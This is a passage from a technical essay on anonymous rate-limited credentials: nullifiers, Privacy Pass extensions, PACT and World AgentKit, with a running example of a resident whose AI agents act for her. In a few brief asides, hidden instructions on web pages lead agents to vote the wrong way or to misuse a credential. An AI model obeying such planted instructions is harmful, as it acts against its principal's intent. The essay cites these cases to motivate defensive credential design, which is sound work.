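After three comments on Monday, Ana has used 7c1e, 04d9 and b35a. For a fourth, she has to reuse slot 1, 2 or 3, and the forum will receive a value it already has. She can't produce a valid proof with slot 4, a made-up number, or a secret the issuer hasn't enrolled. She can't use Tuesday's values because the forum decides which context and epoch a proof must use. So each enrolled secret allows at most three comments a day, however many agents have a copy of it.

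The two forums can't tell that 7c1e and e2f4 both come from Ana, because checking would require her secret. For the same reason, the street forum can't tell that its own three values belong to one person. This protection depends on the secret being long and random, because a forum could find a short one by trying every possibility, as with hashed ID numbers. The issuer must sign the secret blindly, because if it knew the secret, it could compute Ana's nullifiers itself.

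Each context also needs a single label that no other context uses. If both forums called themselves "forum", Ana's values would match on both sites. If the city accepted two labels for one consultation, she could vote twice.

Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC) bring this approach to Privacy Pass. As Cloudflare describes them, a user obtains one credential and can present it up to *N* times at each site that can verify it, including in concurrent requests. IETF's *Privacy Pass (privacypass) Internet Drafts* lists a working-group draft of the cryptography dated 2 March 2026.

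### When overuse reveals the secret

The forum can refuse a fourth comment because it keeps one list of used values. Some systems have no such list. In a peer-to-peer messaging network, for example, Ana could send two messages with the same nullifier to opposite sides of the network, and each side would accept one before they exchanged records. The prospect of a later penalty can discourage her from trying.

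Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues designed a scheme with this kind of penalty, called periodic *n*-times anonymous authentication, in *How to Win the Clone Wars* (2006). The "clones" are copies of a subscriber's credential. A user enrols once and can authenticate up to *n* times in each period. Each use takes one of the period's *n* slots and carries a serial number, which works like a nullifier, and a tag that combines her identity with a mask. If she uses the same slot twice, the serial numbers match, and the verifier can combine the two tags to cancel the mask and identify her. An honest user can repeat a slot by accident, for example if her device crashes and loses its record of the last use, so one extension allows a limited number of repeats without identifying her.

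Rate-limiting nullifiers, which Ethereum developers proposed for stopping spam in anonymous messaging, use a line to do something similar. The holder's secret *s* is the point where the line crosses the vertical axis, and its slope *b* depends on *s*, the context, the epoch and the slot. Each message carries one point (*x*, *y*) on the line

*y* = *s* + *bx*

where *x* is a hash of the message. It also carries a nullifier computed from the slope, and a zero-knowledge proof that the sender has calculated everything correctly.

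Let *s* = 7 and *b* = 4. If the first message has *x* = 2, then *y* = 7 + 4 × 2 = 15. Infinitely many lines pass through (2, 15), so this point alone doesn't reveal where the line crosses the axis. If Ana uses the slot again for a message with *x* = 5, then *y* = 7 + 4 × 5 = 27. The matching nullifiers show that both points are on one line, and anyone can now solve for it:

*b* = (27 − 15) / (5 − 2) = 4

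*s* = 15 − 4 × 2 = 7

With *k* = 3, Ana has three lines per epoch and can safely send one message on each. A fourth message must put a second point on one of them. Resending the same message gives the same point and reveals nothing. Real systems do this arithmetic modulo a large prime, so that a single point is consistent with every possible secret.

The penalty may be harsher than it looks, because anyone with *s* can recompute Ana's old nullifiers and link all the messages she has ever sent with it, even in contexts where she stayed within the limit. Two of her agents could also trigger the penalty by accident if both picked slot 2. The secret doesn't reveal her name, though, so any penalty beyond the loss of privacy needs a deposit or a record tied to the secret. For the consultation, rejecting duplicates is simpler and safer, because the city can keep one complete list.

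### One key per person, and what a proof of security covers

SyRA, which Crites, Kiayias and colleagues introduced in 2024, largely avoids the problem of replacing credentials on lost phones. Porcelli describes SyRA as turning an existing identity into one unlinkable pseudonym per context. The issuer calculates each holder's key from its own secret and an identifier unique to that person, such as a national ID number. If Ana enrols again, she gets the same key and the same pseudonyms, so the issuer can replace a lost key without giving her a second vote. It doesn't need to keep a list of the people it has enrolled.

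However, whoever stole the phone still has a working copy of the key. If the issuer alone can recreate Ana's key from her ID number, it can also vote as her and recognise her pseudonyms. Several organisations can each hold part of the issuer's secret so that none of them can do this alone, but residents then have to trust them not to collude.

*A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) supplements personhood credentials with verifiable relationship credentials, which people issue to each other to record reputation and real-world interactions. A holder can use zero-knowledge proofs to combine the two kinds of credentials, for example to show that she is a unique person whom several others have met.

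The framework defines what such a system should achieve by describing an "ideal functionality", an imaginary, perfectly honest party that does the whole job itself. Ana would give this party all her credentials, and it would tell the city only whether to count her. A proof of security then shows that an attacker can't learn or do anything more against the real protocol than against the imaginary party. Choudhuri and colleagues define ideal functionalities that cover resistance to Sybil attacks, authenticated personhood and unlinkability across contexts, and give constructions that meet them. SyRA's designers used the same method for a narrower goal, one pseudonym per context.

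These proofs are valuable because privacy protocols often fail in subtle ways when attackers combine several sessions. But the ideal party counts whatever identities the issuer has approved. If Ana has enrolled twice, the proof even guarantees that nobody can link her two credentials. Neither relationship credentials nor vouching at enrolment solves this problem.

### Counters that a service can change but not read

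A fixed limit suits a vote, but many services want to adjust limits over time. A free translation service might start everyone with 100 credits, deduct one for an ordinary request and 20 for a suspicious one, and give regular users extra. If it wrote the balance on a signed token and replaced the token after each request, it could track a user by giving her an unusual balance. For example, it could give Ana 7,313 credits and recognise her when she came back with 7,312.

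Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT), designed by Samuel Schlesinger and Jonathan Katz, hide the balance. In simplified form, the credential contains

*g*ᴮ × *h*ʳ

where *g* and *h* are public numbers, *B* is the balance and *r* is a random number that disguises it. To charge one credit, the service multiplies by *g*⁻¹, which gives *g*ᴮ⁻¹ × *h*ʳ. The balance has gone down by one, and the service hasn't learned what it is. Multiplying by *g* instead would add a credit.

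Before the service does this, the holder must prove that her balance covers the charge. Otherwise a balance of zero would become −1, which in modular arithmetic equals an enormous positive number. She can prove that a balance is within range by writing it in binary. For a balance of 12, she proves in zero knowledge that each of four hidden digits is 0 or 1, and that the digits, multiplied by 8, 4, 2 and 1 respectively, add up to the hidden balance.

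Each credential also has a nullifier, which the service records so that she can use the credential only once. The service then returns a new credential with the updated balance and a new disguise. If it decides that a request was an attack, it can withhold the new credential, which ends her access without identifying her.

Schlesinger, in *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration*, lists this kind of revocation among the reasons to prefer ACT. Another reason is that only one request can use a credential at a time. This keeps a holder from sending a burst of requests before the service can react, but it also makes her agents take turns. According to Schlesinger, Cloudflare and Google are exploring ACT to rate-limit requests from AI agents.

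Cloudflare has timed these methods with its own software. VOPRF tokens, in the second row, are a faster kind of single-use token that only someone with the issuer's private key can check.

| Method | Server's time to issue 1,000 uses | Holder's time per use | Server's time per use | Data sent per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind RSA tokens | 2.69 s | Negligible | 0.037 ms | 300 bytes |
| VOPRF tokens, issued in a batch | 99 ms | Negligible | 0.057 ms | 96 bytes |
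| ARC | 1.35 ms | 0.735 ms | 0.740 ms | 288 bytes |
| ACT | 0.25 ms | 1.74 ms | 1.785 ms | 1,867 bytes |

ARC and ACT move most of the computation from issuance to use. Cloudflare concludes that single-use tokens still take less server time overall. Its figures support this for VOPRF tokens, at about 0.16 ms per use including issuance, but not for Blind RSA tokens, at 2.7 ms. The ARC figures may be too low, because the version Cloudflare timed had no range proof, which would show that a slot number is within the limit without revealing the number. ACT sends more data because it includes a range proof.

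These differences hardly matter for the consultation, since even at 2.7 ms each, 10,000 ballots would take one processor 27 seconds. Who can check the credentials matters more. In the versions Cloudflare describes, a site needs the issuer's private key to verify ARC or ACT, so the city could also create as many credentials as it liked. Residents who suspect the city of stuffing the ballot box would prefer Blind RSA, which the city can check with a public key, or the variants of ARC and ACT that also allow this but need more computation.

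### Private Access Control Tokens

Ana can get around a hidden counter by throwing the credential away when her balance runs low and asking for a new one. The service therefore has to tie the first credential to something she can't easily get more of.

Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) would let sites borrow that scarce thing from each other. Thubron (2026), in *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Edge, and Firefox to tackle bot traffic*, reports that Cloudflare is developing the system with Google, Mozilla, Microsoft and Shopify. The group announced it in June 2026. Mozilla's account of the design has two kinds of organisation, anchors and moderators:

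1. An anchor is a site that already has a relationship with the user, such as a VPN company she subscribes to. It gives her a small batch of endorsements, which are blind-signed tokens.
2. A moderator sets the limits for one or more sites, and often is the site itself. When she first visits, her browser spends an endorsement from an anchor that the moderator trusts, and receives a credential with a hidden balance.
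3. On later visits the browser presents the credential, and the moderator raises the balance, lowers it or refuses to return it.

An agent can carry its user's credential, in which case the user's balance falls if the agent misbehaves. An operator can also set up its own anchor and vouch for its agents.

Ordinary blind signatures would reveal which anchor signed an endorsement, and so where the user has an account. A list of several such accounts could be enough to recognise her. PACT therefore uses issuer blinding, in which the browser proves that the signature is valid under one of the moderator's accepted keys without revealing which. *MoLE Protocols* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) proposes an "OR proof" for this. Such a proof can make use of the fact that an exchange can be faked when the challenge is known in advance. If there are three keys, the browser fakes the exchanges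 for the two it has no signature for and does the third honestly, and the moderator can't tell which one was honest. The three challenges have to add up to a number the browser can't control, so it can choose only two of them freely and can't fake all three exchanges.

The same draft describes another route called Longfellow for documents that people already have, such as mobile driving licences. The anchor doesn't have to take part, and the holder proves in zero knowledge that an accepted issuer signed her document. But the nullifier in this version depends only on a secret and the epoch and not, as Porcelli notes, on the site. Two moderators that saw the same document in the same epoch could therefore apparently match the values and link the visits. Including the context in the nullifier, as in the slot formula, would prevent this.

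### Why new users start at the weakest anchor's level

Issuer blinding restricts what a moderator can offer. Suppose a recipe site trusts a bank, a VPN company and a free email service. Ana can get only one endorsement each from the bank and the VPN company, but she opens 50 email accounts and gets 50 more. If each new credential starts with 100 page views, her 52 endorsements give her 5,200 page views. *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) gives the general rule that someone with *E* endorsements, who can make *X* requests before the moderator cuts off a credential, gets *X* × *E* requests in total.

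Ideally, the site would start the bank's customers at 100 page views and the email users at 2, but it doesn't know which anchor a new user came from, and different starting balances would reveal it. It therefore has to start everyone at 2, the level that is safe for the email service. This limits Ana to 104 page views in total, but the bank's honest customers also start with only 2.

Credentials can gain more access over time through good behaviour, which helps honest users on a site they visit often. It would also help Ana if her agents behaved well for a while. But it doesn't help in a vote, because each person acts only once and a ballot can't start at a fiftieth of a vote and grow. The city would need every anchor to be strict, and the anchors together to give each resident only one endorsement, which brings back the problem of comparing enrolments.

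### The PACT drafts and their critics

PACT is at an early stage. Trouton (2025) brought the proposal to a web-standards group for discussion in December 2025, and engineers worked out an architecture at a London workshop the following May. Schlesinger (2026) reported that they planned a side meeting at the IETF's Vienna conference to decide how to proceed. The two MoLE drafts, dated 6 July 2026, are individual proposals that expire in January 2027. They mark several parts as unfinished, including key rotation, and the protocol draft states that its designs aren't final. The IETF has since created a mailing list for MoLE, but the list isn't part of a working group.

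The technology blog ai.rud.is accepts that the cryptography is sound but objects that nobody has decided who may issue tokens. It expects tokens to begin as a convenience for skipping CAPTCHAs. Sites would then grow more suspicious of visitors without tokens, until those visitors could hardly get in, although nobody chose that outcome. Archives, security researchers, Tor users and people with unusual browsers would suffer most. The blog also predicts that people will farm and sell tokens, and that issuers will respond by requiring approved hardware, which would give device makers control over access to the web.

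Mozilla shares some of these worries and rejects hardware-based schemes because of them. It argues that PACT avoids lock-in because each site chooses its moderator and each moderator chooses its anchors. A visitor without an endorsement could still get a first credential by solving a CAPTCHA or opening an account. The July drafts, which came after the blog post, also let any organisation become an anchor without permission from a central body.

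That answers the objection in principle, but moderators have practical reasons to trust only a few large anchors. A moderator that accepts one weak anchor has to lower the starting balance for everyone, so dropping that anchor improves the service for everyone else. Moderators are most likely to drop the anchors that are easy to join, which may be the only ones available to people without a bank account or a paid subscription. Issuer blinding makes this worse because a moderator can't see which anchor its abusive visitors came from, so it can't easily try out a new one. To address this, Mozilla proposes that browsers submit encrypted reports that reveal only a total score for each anchor. The architecture draft has a heading for this feedback but no text under it. Schlesinger and colleagues also concede that moderators benefit from scale, since a large one sees more of each visitor's behaviour.

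### What has to hold for the limit and the anonymity

The limit and the anonymity depend on different assumptions. The limit holds only if attackers can't forge signatures or proofs and the issuer's private key stays secret. Someone who steals an anchor's key can produce unlimited endorsements. The verifier must also keep its list of used values for the whole epoch. If it deletes entries early, Ana can spend her old tokens again.

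Anonymity depends on everyone using the same public keys. A dishonest issuer could sign Ana's tokens with a key it uses for nobody else, and recognise them wherever she spent them. A moderator could also pad its list of anchors with fake ones, so that a list of 20 hides the user among the customers of only one real company. Browsers can defend against the first attack by checking that everyone sees the same keys, for example in a public log, but for the second they need some way to confirm that the anchors are real.

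An attacker who got a quantum computer in 2040 couldn't use it to cast extra ballots in a consultation that closed in 2026, but might be able to work out who cast which ballot if they had recorded the exchanges. Schlesinger and colleagues therefore want MoLE's privacy to withstand quantum attacks from the start, while its limits on use need to hold only until attackers have such a computer.

### Leaks outside the protocol

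Even perfect cryptography doesn't hide a user's IP address. If Ana's phone fetches a token and files her ballot from the same home IP address, the issuer and the city can use it to match the two. Tor hides the address, though sites often challenge or block its users.

Timing can be nearly as revealing. If 2,000 residents vote over 30 days, fewer than three vote per hour on average. If each phone fetches its token just before voting, the issuer and the city can compare logs and narrow most ballots down to a few people. If all the phones fetch their tokens before voting opens, each ballot could belong to any of the 2,000. Schlesinger and colleagues also advise against fetching endorsements on demand. They add that a moderator can deliberately delay its reply to a new user and then watch for a visitor who arrives late by the same amount.

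A credential that can be used in only one exchange at a time leaks information in a subtler way. A moderator could start an exchange with Ana, leave it unfinished, and ask visitors in other sessions to present a credential. A visitor who can't may be Ana, because her only credential is still in use.

Ana's anonymity also depends on how many people hold a valid credential for the same context and epoch, because a nullifier hides her only among them. If only four residents enrol for a neighbourhood poll, she has at most three others to hide among. Shorter epochs let the verifier keep a shorter list but divide users into smaller groups. Browser makers could block credentials until enough people have them, but this would delay the first users of any new service.

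Cloudflare observes that agents on a shared platform use the same software and a small range of network addresses, which makes it harder for a website to tell their users apart. If Ana and 300 other residents vote through one platform, the city sees 301 similar connections, but the platform can still see how each of them voted.

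## Sharing one person's limit among several agents

A limit enforced with nullifiers applies to each secret, so the limit on Ana depends on whose secret her agents use. If each agent computed nullifiers from its own key, a forum with a limit of *k* comments would accept *k* from every agent, and her 500 agents could post 500 × *k*. The quota therefore has to be tied to the principal's secret, so that adding an agent key doesn't increase it. Each agent can still have its own key, which is useful for signing requests and for shutting down one agent without the others.

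World's identity system already separates keys from quotas. According to the code documentation for World ID, one account can register several authenticator keys, up to a maximum, while the nullifier guarantees that the World ID is unique. Ana would therefore still count as one person if she registered a second key.

Agents complicate this because they often act when Ana isn't around. They need a way to use a quota that depends on her secret, preferably without having the secret.

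### Four ways to hand over a quota

The simplest way to share the limit is to give every agent Ana's secret. Each agent can then compute its own nullifiers and proofs, even while her phone is off. But a thief who copies the secret from one agent can use all her remaining slots at every site that accepts the credential, and her slots in later epochs too, until the credential expires or the issuer revokes it. He can also recompute her old nullifiers and link her past activity. Even without a thief, an agent that only needs to post on a forum could also vote in the city's consultation, and a hidden instruction on a web page might get it to do so.

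Ana could instead keep the secret on her phone and give each agent a few ready-made tokens. Blind-signed tokens suit this well, because each is just a number and a signature. A thief gets only the tokens that the agent still has, though he can use them at other sites if they aren't tied to the intended one. Leaving an agent more tokens lets it work longer without Ana, but also lets a thief take more. If she goes away for a week and leaves three tokens for each day, a thief could take 21. Nullifiers are harder to prepare in advance, because a site may require each proof to include a random number that it picks at the time of the visit.

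A third option is for Ana to approve each use on her phone. The agent sends a request to the phone, which shows her the proposed action and computes the proof if she agrees. A thief who controls the agent can't use any of her limit without her approval, but he can send requests and hope that she approves one without reading it. This works well for a single ballot, because the phone can show her whether the vote is yes or no, and the proof can cover a hash of the ballot so that the agent can't change it afterwards. Ben, whose agent followed a hidden instruction and voted the wrong way, would have had a chance to notice. But Ana won't want to approve hundreds of searches, and her agents have to stop whenever she is offline.

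ForkLog reports that Vercel, a platform for building web applications, has integrated World's verification so that developers can require human approval at any step in an agent's work.

Finally, Ana's phone could certify an agent's key. The phone computes a nullifier and a proof that also covers the agent's public key, which authorizes that key to act under that nullifier. The agent signs its requests with its own private key, so a thief who copies only the certificate can't use it. Ana's secret stays on her phone, which can be off while the agent works.

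A certificate can assign particular slots to one agent. Alternatively, Ana can certify all her agents under one pseudonym, and the site can keep a single counter for them. The two methods have quite different consequences for theft and privacy.

| What the agent gets | What a stolen or misled agent could spend | Does it work while the principal is offline? | Can a site link sibling agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
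| The principal's secret | Every remaining slot at every site, until the credential expires or the issuer revokes it | Yes | Not from their nullifiers, unless two agents use the same slot |
| Ready-made tokens | The tokens it holds | Yes, until they run out | Not from the tokens |
| Approval of each use | Only what the principal approves, perhaps by mistake | No | Not from the approvals, if each uses a different slot |
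| A certified key with its own slots | Its own remaining slots, until sites stop accepting the key | Yes | Not from the certificates, though a site can link one agent's own uses |
| A certified key with a shared counter | Everything left in the shared quota, until sites stop accepting the key | Yes | Yes |

Linking sibling agents lets them share a counter, so any of Ana's agents can use whatever is left of her limit, and two agents can't try to use the same slot. Linking also lets a site treat the agents as a group if one of them behaves badly. Separate slots give Ana more privacy, because the site can enforce the total without learning which agents are hers.

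With a quota of one, two agents can't hide that they share a principal if both try to use it. If two of Ana's agents file ballots, both must present the same nullifier, which links them. The city needs that link to reject the second ballot, but it doesn't need to recognise Ana at the library or in the next consultation.

### Dividing ten slots among three agents

Suppose the street forum raises its limit to ten comments a day, and Ana has three agents that answer questions there for her, one about parking, one about buses and one about deliveries. She gives the parking agent slots 1 to 4, the bus agent slots 5 to 7 and the delivery agent slots 8 to 10. As long as each agent uses only its own slots, once each, all ten nullifiers differ, and the forum can't tell from the nullifiers that one person is behind all ten comments.

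Now suppose she gives all three agents her secret and forgets to divide the slots. The parking agent starts with slot 1 and sends its comment with the nullifier 7c1e. The bus agent also starts with slot 1 and computes 7c1e, because the secret, forum, day and slot are the same. The forum has already received that value, so it refuses the comment. The bus agent then tries slot 2 and sends 04d9, which the forum accepts.

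The retry solves the collision but reduces Ana's privacy. Because the parking agent and the bus agent both used 7c1e, the forum can link them to the same principal. If the bus agent's two attempts came over the same connection, the forum can also link 04d9 to her. With rate-limiting nullifiers, the collision would be much worse, because two different comments in one slot would expose her secret.

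Choosing slots at random still causes too many collisions. If each of the three agents picks one of the ten slots for its first comment, the chance that at least two pick the same slot is 1 − (10 × 9 × 8) / 10³ = 28%. A coordinator could give out one slot at a time, but every agent would have to be able to reach the coordinator.

Fixed shares prevent collisions but can waste slots. On a day when most questions are about parking, the parking agent might use its four slots by noon while the other two agents have posted only once between them. Ana could move slot 7 from the bus agent to the parking agent. If the bus agent doesn't get the message and both agents use slot 7, the forum accepts the first comment and refuses the second. Ana stays within her cap, but the collision again reveals that the two agents belong to the same person.

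### Getting unused slots back

Suppose someone takes over the delivery agent after it has used slot 8. Whether Ana can recover slots 9 and 10 depends on how she handed them over.

If the agent has her secret, she can't recover just those two slots. The issuer has to revoke her whole credential, which also stops the parking and bus agents. It also can't safely give her a new secret that day, because a new secret would come with ten new slots.

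If the agent has ready-made tokens and Ana kept copies, she can try to spend them before the thief does. The forum accepts each token only once, so she recovers each slot whose token she spends first. Without copies, she loses both slots for the day unless the issuer can replace unused tokens without letting her spend the old ones too.

Approvals avoid the problem. Her phone never gave the agent slots 9 and 10, so she can refuse its requests and use the slots elsewhere.

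With certified keys, she can ask the forum to stop accepting the delivery agent's key. She can prove her right to do this without revealing her name, by proving in zero knowledge that she knows the secret behind the key's certificate. She can then certify slots 9 and 10 for another agent. The thief may still use those slots until the forum processes her request.

Slot 8 must stay used in all these cases. If the forum deleted a key's used nullifiers when it revoked the key, Ana could post with one agent, revoke it, certify another for the same slot and post again, repeating this as often as she liked. The forum therefore needs a list of used nullifiers that doesn't change when agents are certified or revoked.

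### World AgentKit

World launched AgentKit as a beta in March 2026, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. AgentKit uses certified keys with a shared counter. AgentLair (2026) describes it as an extension to x402, a payment protocol that lets a site answer an agent's request with a price and lets the agent pay in a digital currency without asking a person each time. With AgentKit, the site can offer free or cheaper access to agents with a verified person behind them.

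Exa, a search service for AI agents, offers each verified person 100 free searches a month. If Ana used the process described in Exa's *World AgentKit*, it would work like this:

1. She registers the address of her agent's wallet and approves the registration in World's app. The wallet is a key pair that can also hold money, and the registration goes into AgentBook, a program on a public blockchain.
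2. The agent asks Exa for a search. Exa replies with a request for payment and a challenge to sign.
3. The agent signs the challenge with its wallet key and repeats the request.
4. Exa checks the signature, looks up the wallet in AgentBook and finds an anonymous identifier called a `humanId`.
5. If that identifier has free searches left, Exa runs the search. Otherwise the agent has to pay.

Worldcoin's own instructions, *Using AgentKit as an Agent*, confirm the main parts of this. Registration happens once per wallet and ties the wallet to an anonymous human identifier on the blockchain. Browserbase, which supplies web browsers for agents and also accepts AgentKit, says the wallet's owner must have had her irises scanned by an Orb to register.

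Ana doesn't need to be online after registration. Each request carries the wallet's address and signature. By default, a challenge expires after five minutes, so a thief can't keep using an old signed response.

Exa's context is one type of request, its epoch is a calendar month and its quota is 100. It counts searches separately from requests for page contents, so Ana can make up to 200 free requests a month. If each of her 500 agents had a separate quota, she could make 100,000.

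The cap depends on which of AgentKit's three access modes the site chooses. In free-trial mode, Worldcoin specifies that the number of free requests is per human, not per agent. Another mode gives a percentage discount. In the fully free mode, human-backed agents never pay, so all 500 of Ana's agents would qualify. The site would know that a person stood behind each agent, but it would have no limit on how many requests that person made.

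#### Linking one person's agents

Exa can link Ana's agents to each other because all their wallets lead to the same `humanId`. This is deliberate, and an article on MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, presents it as a benefit that websites can recognise when several agents trace back to one person.

The agents also appear to be linkable across sites. A site looks up only the wallet's address, so the result doesn't depend on which site is asking. Exa and Browserbase should therefore get the same identifier for Ana, even if she uses a different wallet with each. AgentBook is on a public blockchain, so someone who has never dealt with her agents could probably group their wallets too.

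World's older login system gives users more privacy in this respect. Worldcoin's *Protocol Internals* describes the user identifier as a nullifier specific to one application. Applications can still limit how often each person verifies. Worldcoin's *Technical Reference* describes a default limit of one verification per person for each action, which the application can raise.

AgentKit seems to have given up that protection for convenience. Ana registers a wallet once and can then use it at any participating site without opening the app again. To keep her identifiers separate, she would need a different certificate for each site. Her phone could make some in advance, but an agent that found a new site would have to wait for her to open the app.

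AgentKit gives the site only an identifier, but payments can reveal more. Browserbase notes that the same wallet can pay for sessions and prove that a human backs the agent. If Ana uses one wallet for both, anyone who can see the wallet's payments can connect them to her `humanId`, and a company that sold her the currency may know her name.

A thief who copied the wallet's private key could spend any money in the wallet and use up what was left of Ana's shared quota at every participating site. The instructions for agents include a command for registering a wallet but none for removing one. Ana could register a replacement, but it would share the old counter, so she would get no extra searches and the thief could still use up her remaining ones.

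#### From the beta to wider use

World has since tried to make its tools easier to adopt. In April 2026 it upgraded the World ID protocol, began releasing it as open source and announced a separate app for storing credentials (Axios, *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services*, 2026). According to the same article, World has struggled to get ordinary internet users to sign up. A shop that relied on AgentKit alone would therefore turn away most of its customers' agents.

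In June, World opened AgentKit to users of several popular agents, including Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit as it bids to verify the humans* describes a simpler setup in which users connect their World ID through a service called ToolRouter, generate an access key and link their agent.

World demonstrated the system by giving agents access to 500 hats, with a limit of one per verified person. The agents found the shop through Exa, applied a discount and completed the orders. People in the United States, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom claimed all 500, and Unchained reports that creating extra agents didn't entitle anyone to extra hats. The limit worked in this shop, but few people would go to much trouble for a second hat, so the result is weak evidence about whether it would hold in a vote with money at stake.

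Self Protocol's *Self Agent ID* registers each agent's key on a blockchain under a zero-knowledge proof based on a passport, and an example in its documentation sets a limit of three agents per person. That limit keeps Ana from registering 500 agents, but the service still has to decide how to count her agents' actions. If the service allowed each agent ten comments, Ana would get 30. It would have to make all three agents share ten comments to keep the forum's limit.

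### The Clear Human Web

AgentKit limits a person's use by letting sites link her agents. Porcelli's Clear Human Web, last revised at the end of October 2026, tries to limit use without letting sites do this. It would be a part of the public web where each site admits only software that a person vouches for, plus any openly identified crawlers the site chooses to allow. Nobody has deployed it, but Porcelli analyses what it would guarantee against seven kinds of adversary, including sites that collude with an issuer and people who sell their tokens.

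The design has five intended properties:

- A person with an EU wallet vouches for every visit, and a person with a wallet publishes every site.
- No site, issuer or government learns from the protocol who reads what or who publishes which site.
- Nobody can use the protocol to link two visits by one person, whether to different sites or in different sessions at the same site.
- One person can appear as at most *k* visitors at a site in one epoch.
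- People may let programs use their quota.

Under the last property, an agent counts as an extension of its principal. If Ana's agent uses one of her tokens to read a site, the site can't distinguish the agent from Ana. An agent that isn't acting for a person can't access the site.

#### How the tokens work

Ana's browser first asks an issuer for a refill. The issuer asks her wallet for proof that it holds her state-issued PID and for a pseudonym that the wallet creates for this issuer. It doesn't ask for her name or other details. The issuer checks that the PID is genuine and current, and records the pseudonym and the number of refills. It then blind-signs *k* tokens, which the browser stores.

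When Ana visits a site, a program called a gate requests a token and lists the issuers it accepts. Her browser sends a token, and the gate checks it with the issuer's public key. If the token is valid and new to this gate, the gate opens a session and sets a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser returns with later requests. Ana can then read without sending more tokens until the session ends.

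In this arrangement only the issuer contacts the wallet, so on Porcelli's reading, websites don't have to register under the EU's rules for companies that ask for wallet data. Tokens expire when the issuer changes its key at the end of the epoch, so sites don't need a list of cancelled tokens.

Ana can give each agent some of her tokens. Each agent can then work while she is offline, and a stolen or misled agent can waste only its share. If an agent makes too many requests and the site ends its session, Ana loses the token that opened that session. She could also open one session and copy the cookie to three agents, which would use only one token but make them look like one visitor. If she uses a separate token for each agent, they count as three visitors, and the site can't link them by their tokens, though it might still link them by their network address.

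Each stored token works once at every gate, so the same token could open one session at the library and another at the newspaper. Ana's browser avoids reusing tokens this way because the two sites could compare them and link her visits. But a thief could use a stolen token at both sites, and a dishonest site could take a token she had spent there and use it at another gate. Her browser can prevent this by requesting a token tied to one site, but it then has to contact the issuer during the visit, and the issuer learns when she went online.

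#### The bound and its conditions

Suppose a site counts each session as a visitor. In one epoch, one person can then count as at most as many visitors as the accepted issuers' quotas of tokens per pseudonym add up to, as with the city's three issuers. This limit holds because each session requires a token that the gate hasn't seen, the gate accepts tokens from only these issuers, and their tokens expire when the epoch ends. If the site accepts two issuers that each allow 20 tokens, Ana can count as at most 40 visitors there, however many agents share the tokens.

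A site also sets how long each session lasts and how many requests it allows per minute. If each session lasts 30 minutes and allows 60 pages a minute, her agents can still read up to 72,000 pages in 40 sessions. The site can lower that limit by shortening sessions or slowing requests, and the new limit applies to each person's tokens rather than to a network address that many people may share.

The bound holds only if every accepted issuer is honest. If one of them signs extra tokens or skips the wallet check, its quota no longer limits anything at any site that accepts its tokens. Sites can remove that issuer from their lists, but only after someone notices. Porcelli leaves open who should maintain those lists and how quickly they should drop a bad issuer.

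The bound also holds only if Ana has one pseudonym at each issuer, which current EU wallets don't enforce. Nothing binds the pseudonym to the PID that the wallet presents with it, so a new pseudonym looks like a new person. Ana can get a refill of 20 tokens, change her pseudonym and ask for another 20. After 25 refills from a single issuer, she has 500 tokens, enough for all her agents to visit one site as different people.

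The issuer could try to count PIDs instead, since a wallet that presents the same signed PID twice is recognisable. But wallets may soon receive batches of PID copies and use each copy once, so that services can't recognise a returning user. That would improve Ana's privacy, but the issuer could no longer count people this way. Porcelli proposes a pseudonym that the wallet limits to one per person. That limit also has to hold across all of the person's wallet installations.

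Even with that limit, the token design wouldn't suit the city's consultation. Ana's browser normally spends a different token for each session, so the issuer has to set *k* high enough to cover all her web browsing. If *k* were 20 and the city accepted each token as a ballot, she could cast 20 ballots.

In the version Porcelli treats as the goal, wallets wouldn't need tokens or issuers. Ana's wallet would prove in zero knowledge that it holds a valid PID and derive one pseudonym for each site and epoch, so *k* would be 1. All her agents would share one pseudonym at the city's site and another at the library's. The city could accept the first ballot and refuse the rest, and the two sites couldn't match her pseudonyms. But several pieces are still missing. The published proof method reveals at least one detail from the wallet, and the European Commission's specifications for such proofs don't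 yet cover pseudonyms.

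## What a limit on identities does to votes, funding and reputation

Suppose the cap works, so that no principal can have more than *k* inputs accepted. The same *k* can still give Ana very different amounts of influence, depending on what the mechanism does with those inputs. A principal's influence is how much she can change the outcome by using her identities as she likes, compared with staying away.

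### Votes and matching funds

In the street consultation each identity has one ballot, so Ana can move the count by *k*.

Under quadratic voting, each voter has a budget of credits, and *V* votes on one issue cost *V*² credits. One vote costs 1 credit and ten cost 100, so people can show how strongly they care, but they need many credits to dominate an issue. A budget of *B* credits buys √*B* votes. If Ana splits the same budget over *k* identities, each buys √(*B*/*k*) votes, and together they have *k* × √(*B*/*k*) = √(*kB*).

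Quadratic funding applies a similar idea to donations. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, proposed it for things like free software or neighbourhood projects, which benefit many people who would each rather let someone else pay. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions, and a sponsor pays whatever the contributors didn't. The project gets 100² = $10,000 if 100 people give $1 each, but only $100 if one person gives $100. If that person splits her $100 equally over *k* identities, the project gets (*k*√(100/*k*))² = 100*k* dollars.

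With *B* = 100, the results are:

| Identities (*k*) | Ballots, one per identity | Quadratic votes from one budget of 100 credits | Quadratic votes if every identity gets its own 100 credits | Project total from a sole contributor of $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | $100 |
| 4 | 4 | 20 | 40 | $400 |
| 25 | 25 | 50 | 250 | $2,500 |

Of the three, quadratic voting gives the smallest advantage to someone with extra identities, provided people vote with a budget they already own. Splitting that budget across 25 identities brings only five times as many votes. If the city gives credits to each identity instead, extra identities also multiply the budget, and Ana gets 25 times as many votes.

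Quadratic funding is the most dangerous case because it pays out cash. If the project is just Ana's own bank account, she gets back her $100 plus $2,400 of the sponsor's money. Suppose instead that 100 people have already given $1 each to a project that Ana also likes. Her $100 raises its total by $2,100 with one identity and by $12,500 with 25. The extra identities multiply her influence by about six, compared with 25 when she is the only contributor, but the sponsor loses more.

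Because sponsors have limited funds, Buterin and colleagues also describe a weaker version, in which a project's total is

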